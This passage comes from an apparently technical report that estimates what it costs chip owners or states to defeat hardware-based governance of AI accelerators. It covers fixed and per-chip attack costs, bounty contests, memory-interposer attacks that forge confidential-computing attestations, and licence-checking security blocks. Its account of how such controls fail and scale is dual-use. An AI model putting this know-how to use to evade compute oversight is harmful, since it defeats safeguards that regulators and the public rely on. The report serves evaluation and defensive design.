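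Tarnovsky said the work took so long mainly because he was learning how to do it. "Once you know what to do, it's not incredibly hard," he told Wilson. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* reported his claim that the technique would work on every Infineon chip based on the same design, including chips in satellite television equipment and the Xbox 360. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, and that independent tests had found it too demanding to affect many users. A vice president added that the attacker gets into only one computer. That argument concerns the marginal cost, and the attacker still pays F only once for a method that works on a whole family of chips.

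### Pricing the items separately

An evaluator with no such case to go by can list the items an attack requires and price each one, which is called bottom-up costing. Anagnostopoulos (2021) collected such prices in *The role of cost in the integration of security features*, a student essay he wrote in 2013–14 while working for a smartcard chip maker. He put an expert's salary at about €45,000 a year and an attack at €75,000 to €370,000, depending on how far the attacker physically penetrates the chip. A laser cutter cost about €30,000, and instruments for electron microscopy and spectroscopy cost €370,000 to €730,000. The prices are second-hand and old, but their range shows that the cost depends strongly on the kind of attack.

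Bottom-up costing can give too low a figure if it counts only salaries. Nine months' salary at €45,000 a year comes to €33,750, a small part of the $200,000 that Tarnovsky's work would have cost commercially. A laboratory's price also has to cover machines, overheads and profit.

Anderson, who wrote the 1996 survey with Kuhn, gave later prices in chapter 18 of his textbook *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020). Ion beam workstations had become so common in physics and materials laboratories that an attacker could rent one for about a hundred dollars an hour. Reverse-engineering services in China charged 30 cents for each logic gate, the basic unit of a digital circuit. A typical smartcard has 100,000 gates, so $30,000 would buy a complete simulation of the chip. Anderson calculated the $30,000 by multiplying these figures and did not take it from a documented job. It also covers only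 part of F, since the attacker still has to use the simulation to find a weakness.

At the same price per gate, reconstructing an AI accelerator with a billion gates would cost $300 million, so an attacker would try to find the part of the chip that enforces the rules and reconstruct only that. If that part had between one and ten million gates, reconstructing it would cost $300,000 to $3 million. Finding it would cost extra because, as Anderson points out, security logic in a large chip can be hidden among billions of other transistors.

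Even those sums are probably too low, because the price dates from a time when most smartcards had features of about 90 nanometres, and AI accelerators are made on much finer processes. Anderson noted that makers of semiconductor test equipment were aiming to support 9-nanometre chips, but he gave no price per gate for work at that scale.

Sample chips cost Tarnovsky almost nothing, but a single AI accelerator can cost tens of thousands of dollars. An owner attacking its own fleet could begin with boards that have failed for other reasons and sacrifice working ones only in later tests.

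Whether to rent or buy equipment depends on how many hours the attacker needs it. Renting at $350 an hour for 2,000 hours costs $700,000, about as much as the more expensive instruments on Anagnostopoulos's list. An attacker who wants secrecy may also prefer to buy, because staff at an outside laboratory could recognise the chip.

Labour is harder to price than machines or software. Anderson considered skilled reverse engineers the scarce resource, since anyone can rent the machines and buy software that reconstructs circuits from images. Estimators also have to guess how long these engineers will need, and they usually cost a plan they expect to work. Bottom-up estimates therefore tend to be too low unless they include a generous allowance for failed approaches.

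### What a state laboratory has already paid for

Anagnostopoulos estimates that a full laboratory costs millions of euros to build and equip. A state laboratory that examines chips for intelligence or forensic work has already made that investment. It owns the microscopes and ion beams, has trained its staff and written its analysis software, and may have reverse-engineered an earlier generation of the same accelerator.

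This spending is sunk, since the state cannot recover it by choosing not to attack the chip, so none of it belongs in F for this attacker. An evaluator who includes the price of the laboratory will overestimate how much F deters the state.

The laboratory's time still has an opportunity cost if other projects need it. Using an idle ion beam costs little more than its operator and supplies, but taking one from another project also means giving up what that project would have achieved. The same is true of salaried staff, and people with this skill are rarely idle. A state therefore saves most on equipment and on knowledge it already has, and least on expert time.

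Some attackers other than states also have such savings. Anderson wrote that IBM's class of funded organisations had come to include commercial competitors and even university teams, and that friendly manufacturers gave his own group samples of their competitors' products to break. Anyone estimating F should therefore specify the attacker as well as the chip.

### Rewards as a measure of the cost to break

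An evaluator can also use a market to estimate the cost, by offering money for an attack and seeing whether anyone delivers one. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed this as a way for software makers to prove their products were secure. It defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it.

When someone collects a reward for an attack, the reward sets an upper bound on the cost to break the product. Schechter reasoned that if a tester sells an attack for $20,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $20,000. To find a lower bound, the maker offers a reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. The maker can then claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward, because anyone who could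 find another vulnerability for less would presumably have done so.

To avoid overpaying, Schechter suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time. The tester with the lowest cost cannot wait indefinitely, because a rival may claim the reward once it exceeds the rival's cost, so the price settles between the lowest and second-lowest costs. These two costs are probably close when many people can do the work, but they might be far apart for an AI accelerator, which few people could attack.

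In this report's terms, the cost to break is F + c, the cost of breaking one chip by the cheapest path. Schechter's example was that a system costing $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who wants money. He added in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts, which is the break-even calculation with a marginal cost of zero. An ordinary reward therefore has the same limitation as a laboratory test on one sample, because testers will look for the cheapest way into a single chip. To price an attack on a fleet, the sponsor would have to pay for an attack that works quickly on a whole batch of chips.

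#### The RP2350 contests

The company behind the Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, tried this with a real chip in 2024. It offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from its new RP2350 microcontroller within a month. When nobody did, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid attacks. The company paid the full prize for each, $80,000 in total.

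The longer deadline may have mattered as much as the extra money. One winner, Marius Muench, described his attack as a multi-month project with many dead ends, so he could hardly have finished it in the first month for any prize. A simple reading of Schechter's rule would have put the cost to break above $10,000 after that month, but it ignores the deadline. The four claims at $20,000 also don't show that the work cost less than that, because the winners gained publicity as well as money, and one of them, the security firm IOActive, used a team of five.

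Schechter's lower bound also requires the maker to repair each flaw, which is much harder in hardware than in software. Raspberry Pi had no fix for two of the attacks and expected to need a new revision of the chip. Until such a revision exists, breaking the old chips costs only as much as copying a known attack.

Raspberry Pi opened another contest in July 2025, for an encryption program hardened against side-channel attacks. It extended the deadline three times, and the contest remained unsolved for more than a year, even though the organisers removed some of the defences in February 2026. In *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*, Tattikota and Immler (2026), of Oregon State University, report that they extracted the key. They began measuring in August 2026 and had proposed an attack by the time the contest closed at the end of October. They collected the measurements with a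 laboratory oscilloscope in a day or two at most.

They did not accept the conditions for winning. The organisers wanted all the software they had used, with no licence limiting what happened to it afterwards, and they say the reward was below normal industry rates. Only one entrant could win, so everyone else would have worked for nothing. This is one side of a dispute, but it gives reasons why a reward may go unclaimed even when people are able to earn it. Ozment (2004) had already conceded in *Bug Auctions* that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because it also reflects transaction costs and risk. If a tester thinks he has a one-in-four chance of finishing first, a $20,000 prize is worth $5,000 to him, and he will stay away if the work costs more.

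Ozment also pointed out that the maker will not hear about flaws that the finder would rather exploit himself or can sell for more on a black market. An owner of governed AI chips is a good example. At the illustrative prices, the margins on all 10,000 of chip B come to $20 million, and no owner would give that up for a prize of $20,000. A reward can show that breaking chip B costs at least $5 million only if people believe the sponsor can pay $5 million.

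### What records of past breaks leave out

Records of past breaks describe attacks that really happened, but they are often vague about money. Sony's PlayStation 2, launched in 2000, checked that accessories were genuine by running a protocol between its graphics chip and small chips in the accessories. Anderson says rival accessory makers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up, but he doesn't itemize the sum. In March 2016 the director of the FBI demanded Apple's help with a locked iPhone 5c, claiming that the bureau could not otherwise open it. Sergei Skorobogatov, a colleague of Anderson's at Cambridge, set out to prove the director wrong and had a working attack by August. The search therefore took about five months at most, but we don't have a figure for its cost.

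Failed attempts to find an attack are rarely reported, but Anderson describes one. From 2000 to 2005, he and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the IBM 4758, a security module for banks. They found serious flaws in the software that most of its customers ran, but never found a way through its physical protection. An average of the costs of known physical attacks would leave out those years of work.

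The record is therefore biased towards chips that were easy to break and people who were good at breaking them. In the 2007 edition of his book, Anderson advised that breaking a good smartcard could take a year and more than a million dollars, with no certainty of success. Tarnovsky's figures, published three years later, are lower for both time and money, but they come from one skilled man's success, while Anderson was describing what an attacker should be prepared to spend.

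Relying on published attacks can also make the estimate too high, because criminals and intelligence agencies seldom publish theirs. An agency with a good laboratory may have broken the same chip for much less than the researcher who published an attack on it spent.

### Why the fixed cost falls

An estimate of F goes out of date because later attackers start with better tools and more knowledge. Laser fault injection, which uses a pulse of light to cause errors in a chip, used to need expensive equipment. Kévin Courdesses, one of the winners of the first RP2350 contest, built his own system on a small budget. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes it as one of the low-cost systems that have brought the cost of such equipment below €1,000. Raspberry Pi later lowered its estimate of the cost and complexity of laser attacks.

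Something similar happened with detecting the faint light that transistors give off when they switch. The researchers who first used this technique against encryption, in 2008, had an expensive light detector. Anderson recounts that within a year Skorobogatov found that a detector sold to hobby astronomers was nearly ideal. Anderson and his colleagues also describe a growing supply of skilled people. Graduate students can practise on medium-grade security chips, and Cambridge runs a course in hardware reverse engineering for them.

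Attackers can also reuse techniques from one design on the next. Raspberry Pi strengthened a later revision of the RP2350 against the kinds of fault used to win the first contest. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes using light emission and laser faults to re-enable debugging access in that revision, with tests on one chip. The researchers had to look for a new attack because the revision blocked earlier ones, but the laser methods they used were not new.

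Once an attack is published, other attackers can skip most of the search. The conference paper *Security through Transparency* demonstrates five attacks on the secure boot of Raspberry Pi's chip and proposes defences against them. Courdesses also published the design of his laser system. Someone who follows such an account still needs equipment, samples and practice, but avoids the cost of exploring approaches that don't work.

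The cost can also rise. In the late 1990s, Anderson writes, everything got broken, and then the pay-television and banking industries improved their chips enough to justify the million-dollar warning of 2007. By 2019 he thought attackers were catching up again, because security chips had mostly stayed at about 100 nanometres while laboratory tools kept improving. He expected the cost of cloning a smartcard to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps to thousands. His point about chips staying at the same process size applies less to AI accelerators, which move to finer processes with each generation.

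### What AI systems change

Carlini and colleagues argued that AI can make it cheaper to find attacks on obscure software. The argument is weaker for hardware, because an attacker can test a copy of a program as often as he likes without damaging anything, while testing a chip can damage it.

Some of the software that protects hardware can be tested in the same way. Anderson describes how Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a flaw in a bank security module in 2019. They automatically tested an emulator that came with the module's development kit, and only then checked the result on a real module. They did not need to use an ion beam or destroy a device. If the firmware of a governed AI chip has a flaw of this kind, and the attacker can get the firmware or an emulator, AI systems could reduce nearly all of F for that path.

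For attacks on the silicon, the evidence is about using machine learning to analyse measurements. Tattikota and Immler recorded three million power measurements from the RP2350 and analysed them with a standard statistical test and a neural network. Both showed that the chip was leaking information about its encryption. The network needed the same measurements as the statistical test, so it saved no laboratory time, and people had already modified the board and chosen the equipment. Tattikota and Immler also note that many deep-learning methods depend on profiling, in which the attacker first trains the system on a device he controls. Profiling generally requires a copy whose key he knows or can set, and the owner of a fleet has thousands of copies but may not know the key to any of them.

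Anderson cites older work in which researchers used machine learning to model circuits meant to give each chip an unpredictable identity. Neither example shows an AI system planning and carrying out a physical attack, or measures how many hours of expert work AI saves. In a cost estimate, AI is likely to reduce the labour of sorting images of a circuit, analysing signals, writing control software and choosing what to try next. It would reduce microscope hours and destroyed samples only if better choices meant fewer experiments.

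### A range for chip B

We have so far used a single invented figure of $5 million for the fixed cost of attacking chip B, where each further chip costs $8,000 to attack. The table shows how an evaluator might arrive at that figure and how far it could be wrong. All inputs are illustrative. A specialist-year costs $300,000, within the range of annual rates implied by Tarnovsky's $200,000 for six to nine months, and a sample accelerator costs $35,000. The low and middle equipment rates are the hourly prices Anderson and Tarnovsky give, and the high rate is double Tarnovsky's to allow for finer processes.

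| Item (illustrative) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach that works | 2 specialist-years: $0.60m | 5 specialist-years: $1.50m | 10 specialist-years: $3.00m |
| Approaches that fail | none: $0 | 4 specialist-years: $1.20m | 30 specialist-years: $9.00m |
| Making the attack repeatable | 1 specialist-year: $0.30m | 3 specialist-years: $0.90m | 6 specialist-years: $1.80m |
| Equipment time | 500 hours at $100: $0.05m | 2,000 hours at $350: $0.70m | 4,000 hours at $700: $2.80m |
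| Sample chips | 6 chips: $0.21m | 20 chips: $0.70m | 60 chips: $2.10m |
| **Fixed cost, F** | **$1.16m** | **$5.00m** | **$18.70m** |

The highest total is about sixteen times the lowest. Both totals are unlikely, because the attacker would have to be lucky or unlucky on every line.

The largest source of uncertainty in F is the work on approaches that fail. With the other lines held at their middle values, changing this one moves F between $3.8 million and $12.8 million. The equipment line has the next largest effect, and changing it alone moves F between $4.35 million and $7.1 million. An evaluator can therefore improve the estimate more by asking experienced attackers how many approaches they would expect to try, and for how long, than by refining equipment prices.

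The attacker still makes a margin of $2,000 on each further chip, so he breaks even at 580 chips under the low estimate, 2,500 under the middle one and 9,350 under the high one. Even under the high estimate, he makes a small profit on the whole fleet of 10,000.

The middle column also shows what different attackers would pay. A state laboratory with idle equipment could save $0.7 million and break even at 2,150 chips. If someone published a working attack, a second attacker could skip the $2.7 million search. That attacker would pay at most $2.3 million to reproduce the attack and make it repeatable, and would break even at 1,150 chips. If AI systems halved all the specialist work but saved no equipment time or samples, F would fall to $3.2 million and the break-even scale to 1,600 chips.

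## Estimating the cost of each further chip

The marginal cost c is what an attacker with a working procedure spends to use it on one more chip. It consists of labour, machine time, chips ruined by the procedure, operating time lost while the chip is out of service, and repeating the attack if an update undoes it. Copying a leaked key to another machine takes only a few seconds of labour, whereas rewiring a chip under an ion beam can involve all five.

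Equipment counts towards c only to the extent that each chip uses it up. If the attacker buys a microscope, its price is part of F, because the same microscope can be used on every chip. If the attacker rents one, the rent for the hours spent on each chip is part of c. A circuit board that has to stay inside the server also counts towards c, because every server needs its own.

Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip gives a rough idea of the cost per chip. Once he knew the technique, he needed six or seven hours for each one. Even if he had used a microscope at $350 an hour throughout, the machine time would have cost at most $2,450. An AI accelerator is larger and denser and, unlike a chip opened only for its secrets, has to run at full speed afterwards.

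For chip B, the costs of treating one accelerator might look like this:

| Paid for each chip treated (illustrative) | Cost |
|---|---|
| Machine time: 4 hours at $350 | $1,400 |
| Labour: 12 hours at $100 | $1,200 |
| Lost operating time: 10 days at $50 | $500 |
| Parts, and refitting the chip to its board | $600 |
| **Treatment cost** | **$3,700** |

This is less than half of the $8,000 assumed for chip B so far. The rest comes from chips that do not survive.

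### Correcting for ruined chips

Suppose each treatment costs T, a share s of the treated chips still work afterwards, and a ruined chip costs R to replace. To end up with one working chip, the attacker has to treat 1/s chips on average and will ruin (1 − s)/s of them. The cost per working chip is therefore

c = (T + R(1 − s)) / s

With T at $3,700, R at $35,000 (the price of a sample accelerator in the previous section) and s at 90 per cent, c is (3,700 + 3,500) / 0.9, or $8,000. Almost half of that pays for replacements, although nine chips in ten survive. Small changes in the survival rate have a large effect:

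| Share of chips that survive (illustrative) | Cost per working chip | Break-even scale, with F at $5m and v at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $4,091 | 847 chips |
| 95% | $5,737 | 1,173 chips |
| 90% | $8,000 | 2,500 chips |
| 86% | $10,000 | none |
| 80% | $13,375 | none |

At a survival rate of 86 per cent or less, the attacker can never recover his fixed cost. Even if the treatment were free, he would lose money at any scale if it ruined more than about 22 per cent of the chips. When chips are expensive, a designer can therefore protect a fleet by raising the risk that an attack ruins the chip, even if the attack is quick.

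The replacement cost can differ from the market price. If export controls prevent the owner from buying another chip, he loses the permitted work that the ruined one would have done, which may be worth more than the market price. If he can practise on boards that are already partly faulty, he loses less. The survival rate is likely to rise with practice, so an evaluator should not assume that a trained team will ruin as many chips as the researchers who developed the attack.

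### Repetition after an update

Some updates close the flaw that an attack depends on, so the attacker has to find another, which is a new fixed cost. Other updates only restore the protection on each chip, for instance by replacing a key. The attacker already knows how to defeat that protection but has to do it again on every chip, which adds to c.

Under the sealed-enclosure proposal of Petrie and colleagues, a chip could stop working if its owner went three months without installing an update. If every update undid the attack, the owner would have to treat each chip about 20 times in five years. Treating chip A would cost $2,000 at $100 a time, still far less than the $10,000 he gains. A second treatment of chip B would bring the cost to $16,000 and make the attack unprofitable. Frequent updates therefore add little protection against attacks that are cheap to repeat.

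*Attacks on Pay-TV* advises operators to plan key updates and exchanges of security modules when they design a system. It also describes a scheme that forces pirates to pay to open another card without disturbing most customers. In its example, the operator has six rows of five keys, and each card holds one key from each row. Pirates who open two cards learn at most two keys in each row. The operator stops using those keys and replaces only the cards whose six keys have all leaked. If the operator distributed the keys at random, it would have to replace at most (2/5)⁶, or about 0.4 per cent, of the remaining cards. The pirates would have to open a third card to get back in, but could then copy its keys without limit.

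### From copied secrets to edited circuits

The marginal cost is lowest when all chips hold the same secret, because an attacker who has extracted it once only has to copy it. Anderson and Kuhn warned against such universal secrets in 1996. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes a recent example in Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million. The computers that process its transactions, called validators, all keep the same master key in a protected area of their processors. By extracting one validator's private key, the researchers could obtain the master key and, with it, the whole network's confidential data.

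A software flaw costs slightly more to exploit, since the attacker has to run something on each machine. Finding the flaw may still require a laboratory. In the 2019 abstract of *When Hardware Attacks scale*, Witteman argued that neglecting hardware security also puts software at risk, because hardware attacks had already made large-scale breaches possible. Like the pay-television pirates, the attacker first opens a few chips, in this case to read code the manufacturer kept hidden. He then looks for a flaw in the code that he can exploit without opening any more chips. The laboratory work and the ruined samples go into F, and c is only the cost of running a program. If the description of an attack includes an ion beam, an evaluator should therefore check whether the attacker needs it for every chip or only for the first few.

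Attacks on confidential computing show how low c can be for a software flaw. Confidential computing is a processor feature that encrypts a cloud customer's data so the cloud operator can't access it, and signs an attestation to prove this. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's version, SEV-SNP. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a dishonest operator could use it to read and change protected memory and forge attestations. The attack needed no physical access and worked every time. Because it takes effect while a server starts up, the marginal cost is roughly that of a restart with altered firmware. AMD issued firmware updates, but in September XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack that used the same internal connections of the processor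 and also forged attestations. An attacker who switched from one to the other would have to pay for new research, but the cost per machine would stay low.

If each chip has its own key and the attacker needs all the keys, he has to repeat the extraction on every chip. Each extraction may take only minutes or hours, as the Dallas microcontroller showed, and it may not require hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation key of an AMD EPYC Milan server processor.

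The marginal cost is usually highest when the attacker has to alter the circuit of every chip. The attacker then pays for skilled labour and machine time on each one, and the work will destroy some of the chips.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing that needed only cheap equipment. According to Chuang and colleagues, services that rely on confidential computing often argue that such attacks require a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. In each of the three, the attacker places a small circuit board called an interposer between a server's memory module and its slot. Some interposers only record the encrypted data passing through, while others interfere with it. A fourth attack followed in September 2026.

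| Attack | Stated equipment price | Generation of memory | Protection attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | under $200 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the home university of some of its authors. The university also said that the attacker needs limited physical access to the server's motherboard. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affects all systems with DDR4 memory. Battering RAM uses a custom-built board to get around the software fixes that Intel and AMD made for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team.

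WireTap uses second-hand electronics to extract the key that signs a server's SGX attestations, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Intel acknowledged that both WireTap and Battering RAM could reach such keys.

TEE.fail extended the WireTap method to newer servers. Earlier researchers had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, and thought a computer hobbyist could carry out the attack. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack".

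Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this type remained outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for not planning any mitigation. This makes some sense for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards and fears only its software. But it leaves a governed AI chip unprotected against its owner, who controls both the building and the operating system.

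Existing Intel processors produce the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same memory address. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change this through an update. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the older version of SGX for personal computers resisted attacks on this weakness because its encryption varied with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to increase the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A fix therefore has to wait for new processors, and may reduce capacity or speed.

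The attacks kept improving in the meantime. The *DDRop* website (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact board that someone can install in minutes. It runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier DDR5 attacks had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The board drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. The researchers could use it to forge attestations on Intel's TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's processors was more limited, that no simple software patch is possible, and that both companies again called the attack outside their threat models.

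None of these sources gives a full cost per machine, but we can estimate it roughly. Three minutes of a technician's time at $100 an hour costs $5. Shutting down, opening and restarting the server might take an hour of labour and lose some computing time. If the board can move to the next server, its price is part of F. If instead every server had to keep a $200 board and contained eight accelerators, the boards would add $25 per accelerator. The marginal cost would then be in the tens of dollars, less than the $100 assumed for chip A.

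The interposers work on server processors, whose memory sits in removable modules. High-end AI accelerators have their main memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker could not simply insert an interposer. But an accelerator's attestation may depend on the server around it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the protected part of an ordinary processor verifies the attestation reports of Nvidia's H100. Chuang and colleagues exploited that dependence to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running workloads on a graphics processor without any protection.

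### When one key vouches for many chips

Giving each chip its own key is supposed to force the attacker to repeat the extraction for every chip. That fails if the verifier accepts one chip's key as evidence about another. With a key from one Intel machine that counted as fully trusted and up to date, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestations on any processor. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. The signatures were genuine in both cases, but they did not show which machine was doing the work.

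An attacker may not need to extract a key. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarised research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that rely on attestation. A client could check a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. An owner might similarly use one compliant machine to pass attestation checks for others that break the rules.

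If extracting one key costs e and the key can vouch for m chips, the marginal cost per chip is e/m, plus whatever it costs to deliver the false statements. Suppose the $8,000 treatment of chip B yields that chip's attestation key. For the fleet of 10,000, with delivery costing nothing, the result depends on m as follows:

| Chips one key can vouch for (illustrative) | Keys to extract | Marginal cost per chip | Total cost, including F |
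|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $8,000 | $85.0m |
| 8 | 1,250 | $1,000 | $15.0m |
| 100 | 100 | $80 | $5.8m |
| 10,000 | 1 | $0.80 | $5.008m |

The physical protection is the same in every row, but in the last row the chip is subject to a class break, even though it is expensive to open and no two chips share a key. The verifier can keep m at 1 by registering every chip, having each one sign a fresh challenge with its own key, and investigating any chip that does not respond.

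Forged attestations are most useful against chips that only report what they do. A chip that needs a licence to keep working will still stop without one, even if its reports are forged, unless the authority issues licences based on those reports. An evaluator therefore has to estimate c separately for reporting and for locking.

In response, several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of individual processors known to be in secure places, according to Chuang and colleagues. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) ties an attestation to a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running the machines endorse them. These measures help a customer who trusts the data centre. With governed AI chips, the data centre may belong to the attacker, so an outside inspector would have to make the list and verify that nobody had opened the servers since.

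### Thousands of locks on one chip

James Petrie, who also led the sealed-enclosure proposal, designed the security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* to raise the cost of altering a chip. Each of the thousands of blocks controls a simple but necessary operation, such as some of the addition or data routing, and counts how many operations its licence still allows. The count starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls with every operation. The block stops its part of the chip whenever the count is zero.

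To renew the licence, a block generates a random number and the licensing authority signs it. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract. The attacker has to defeat the blocks themselves, and Petrie's paper is inconsistent about how many. The introduction says he would have to get around every block, while the description of the design says he would have to disable the majority.

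With 10,000 blocks, the attacker would need 10,000 edits if he had to change every block, or 5,001 if a majority were enough. The paper gives no cost per edit. If each edit took one minute on a machine costing $350 an hour, which is a generous assumption for the attacker, editing every block would cost about $58,000 in machine time per chip, and editing a bare majority about $29,000. Both are well above the illustrative $10,000 value of a broken chip. To get below $10,000, the attacker would have to finish each edit in about 10 seconds when editing every block, or 20 seconds when editing a majority.

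Ruined chips could cost even more than machine time. Petrie suggests placing the security circuits right next to the useful ones, so that any edit risks damaging the chip. If each edit leaves the chip working with probability p, and the attacker makes k edits, the survival rate is

s = pᵏ

Suppose one edit in 10,000 is fatal. After 10,000 edits, about 37 per cent of chips would survive, and the attacker would spend about $60,000 on replacements for each working chip. With 5,001 edits, 61 per cent would survive and replacements would cost about $23,000. These figures exclude labour and machine time. They also assume that a fatal edit makes the whole chip worthless, which may overstate the attacker's losses, because manufacturers often switch off defective parts of an accelerator and sell the rest.

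Petrie also notes that the most advanced chips have features smaller than most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve. This could raise F as well as c, since the attacker may first have to find a tool that can make the edits.

The calculation applies only if the attacker has to defeat the blocks one by one. A design mistake shared by all the blocks, or a flaw in the signature method, could let him defeat them together. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could issue valid licences for every chip it covers. Petrie recommends mixing several block designs and several kinds of cryptography, dividing control of the signing key among independent parties, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions matter at least as much as the number of blocks, because 10,000 blocks that share a flaw protect a chip no better than one block does.

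#### Is there enough room for the blocks?

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester considers the budget tight because he expects the blocks to need circuits that detect induced faults and countermeasures against side-channel attacks. He notes that such protections take up considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals.

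Petrie's figures partly support the objection. The signature circuit needs close to 9,000 gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. That leaves roughly 4,000 of the 40,000 transistors Petrie allows per block for the random number generator, the counter, the controlled operation and any fault detector. But that limit is an estimate, not a physical constraint. If the blocks were five times as large, 10,000 of them would still occupy only 2.5 per cent of the H100's transistors. A designer could also use fewer blocks, though an attacker would then need fewer edits.

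The main design may not need all the countermeasures Ansari lists. Masking, for example, hides a secret key from someone measuring the chip's power consumption, and a block that only checks signatures has no secret key. Petrie's alternative blocks store secrets, so they would need masking. Fault detection is relevant to every version, because an attacker might try to make a block accept an invalid licence. The objection is therefore a good reason to build and test a block before relying on the estimated size, but it does not show that the design is too large to be practical.

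### Would a state edit thousands of chips?

Ansari accepts that states can edit circuits and probe chips, but argues that such attacks do not scale, because treating thousands of chips individually would be "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". This claim is important because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of AI computing as thousands of chips running for several months. An attack that stopped being affordable after a few dozen chips would matter much less.

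The claim is true if c exceeds v, or if the state runs out of machines and skilled people before it has treated enough chips. The paper gives no figure for the cost per chip, a chip's value to a state, or the available laboratory capacity, so it establishes neither condition.

The claim would be wrong on the illustrative figures for chip B. Breaking all 10,000 chips would cost $80 million on top of the research, compared with $350 million to buy them. Allowing for failed chips, the work would take about five ion-beam machines running continuously for a year. A state that had bought the fleet might well do this if each unlocked chip were worth $10,000 to it.

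Ansari's conclusion is much more plausible for Petrie's distributed design. At one minute per edit and 10,000 edits per chip, machine time for the fleet would cost about $580 million and occupy roughly 190 machines for a year, before counting any ruined chips. Even then, a state that could not obtain unrestricted accelerators elsewhere might value each chip at more than its share of that cost.

The claim is least convincing for attacks that need access to every server but don't touch the silicon. A fleet of 10,000 accelerators, at eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If fitting an interposer and restarting the machine took an hour, one technician could modify them all in less than a working year. Knowing that an attack is physical is therefore not enough to judge whether it scales.

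Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture could reach every chip in a production run. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of the finished chips. If the backdoor is in every chip, any sample will contain it, but the examiners still have to recognise it among billions of transistors.

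## Deciding whether the attack pays

The value per chip, v, depends on the attacker's other options and is easy to confuse with the chip's price. An owner who breaks a chip already has it and could have used it for permitted work. He may also be able to do the forbidden work by buying unrestricted smuggled chips, renting computing from someone else, or using a larger number of weaker domestic chips.

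Let w be what the forbidden work on one chip is worth to the owner, a the cost of doing the same work by the cheapest other means, and p what his own chip would earn from permitted work. If a is less than w, his best alternative is to pay a and keep his chip on permitted work. If a is more than w, his best alternative is to comply and go without. In both cases

v = (the smaller of w and a) − p

The v of $10,000 used for chips A and B could come from a w of $60,000, an a of $50,000 and a p of $40,000 (all illustrative). Because v is the difference between two much larger sums, a small percentage change in either can change v by a much larger percentage. If the alternative became 6 per cent cheaper, at $47,000, v would fall to $7,000. Breaking chip B would then never pay, because treating each chip costs $8,000. Chip A would still pay, but the attacker would need about 2,899 chips to break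 even instead of 2,021.

An authority could also limit v by selling permission for the forbidden work, because an owner would then gain no more from breaking a chip than the fee he avoids.

### Prices and rules in late 2026

Prices in China are the clearest evidence of what buyers will pay for unrestricted computing, because the United States bans the export of Nvidia's best accelerators there. In November 2026, dealers in Shenzhen asked $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300 chips, Nvidia's most advanced. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, citing a Washington Post investigation, puts the American price at $500,000 to $600,000. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives a similar price for China but $770,000 to $1.2 million for the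 United States. One chip therefore costs about $375,000 to $425,000 in China and $62,500 to $150,000 in the United States.

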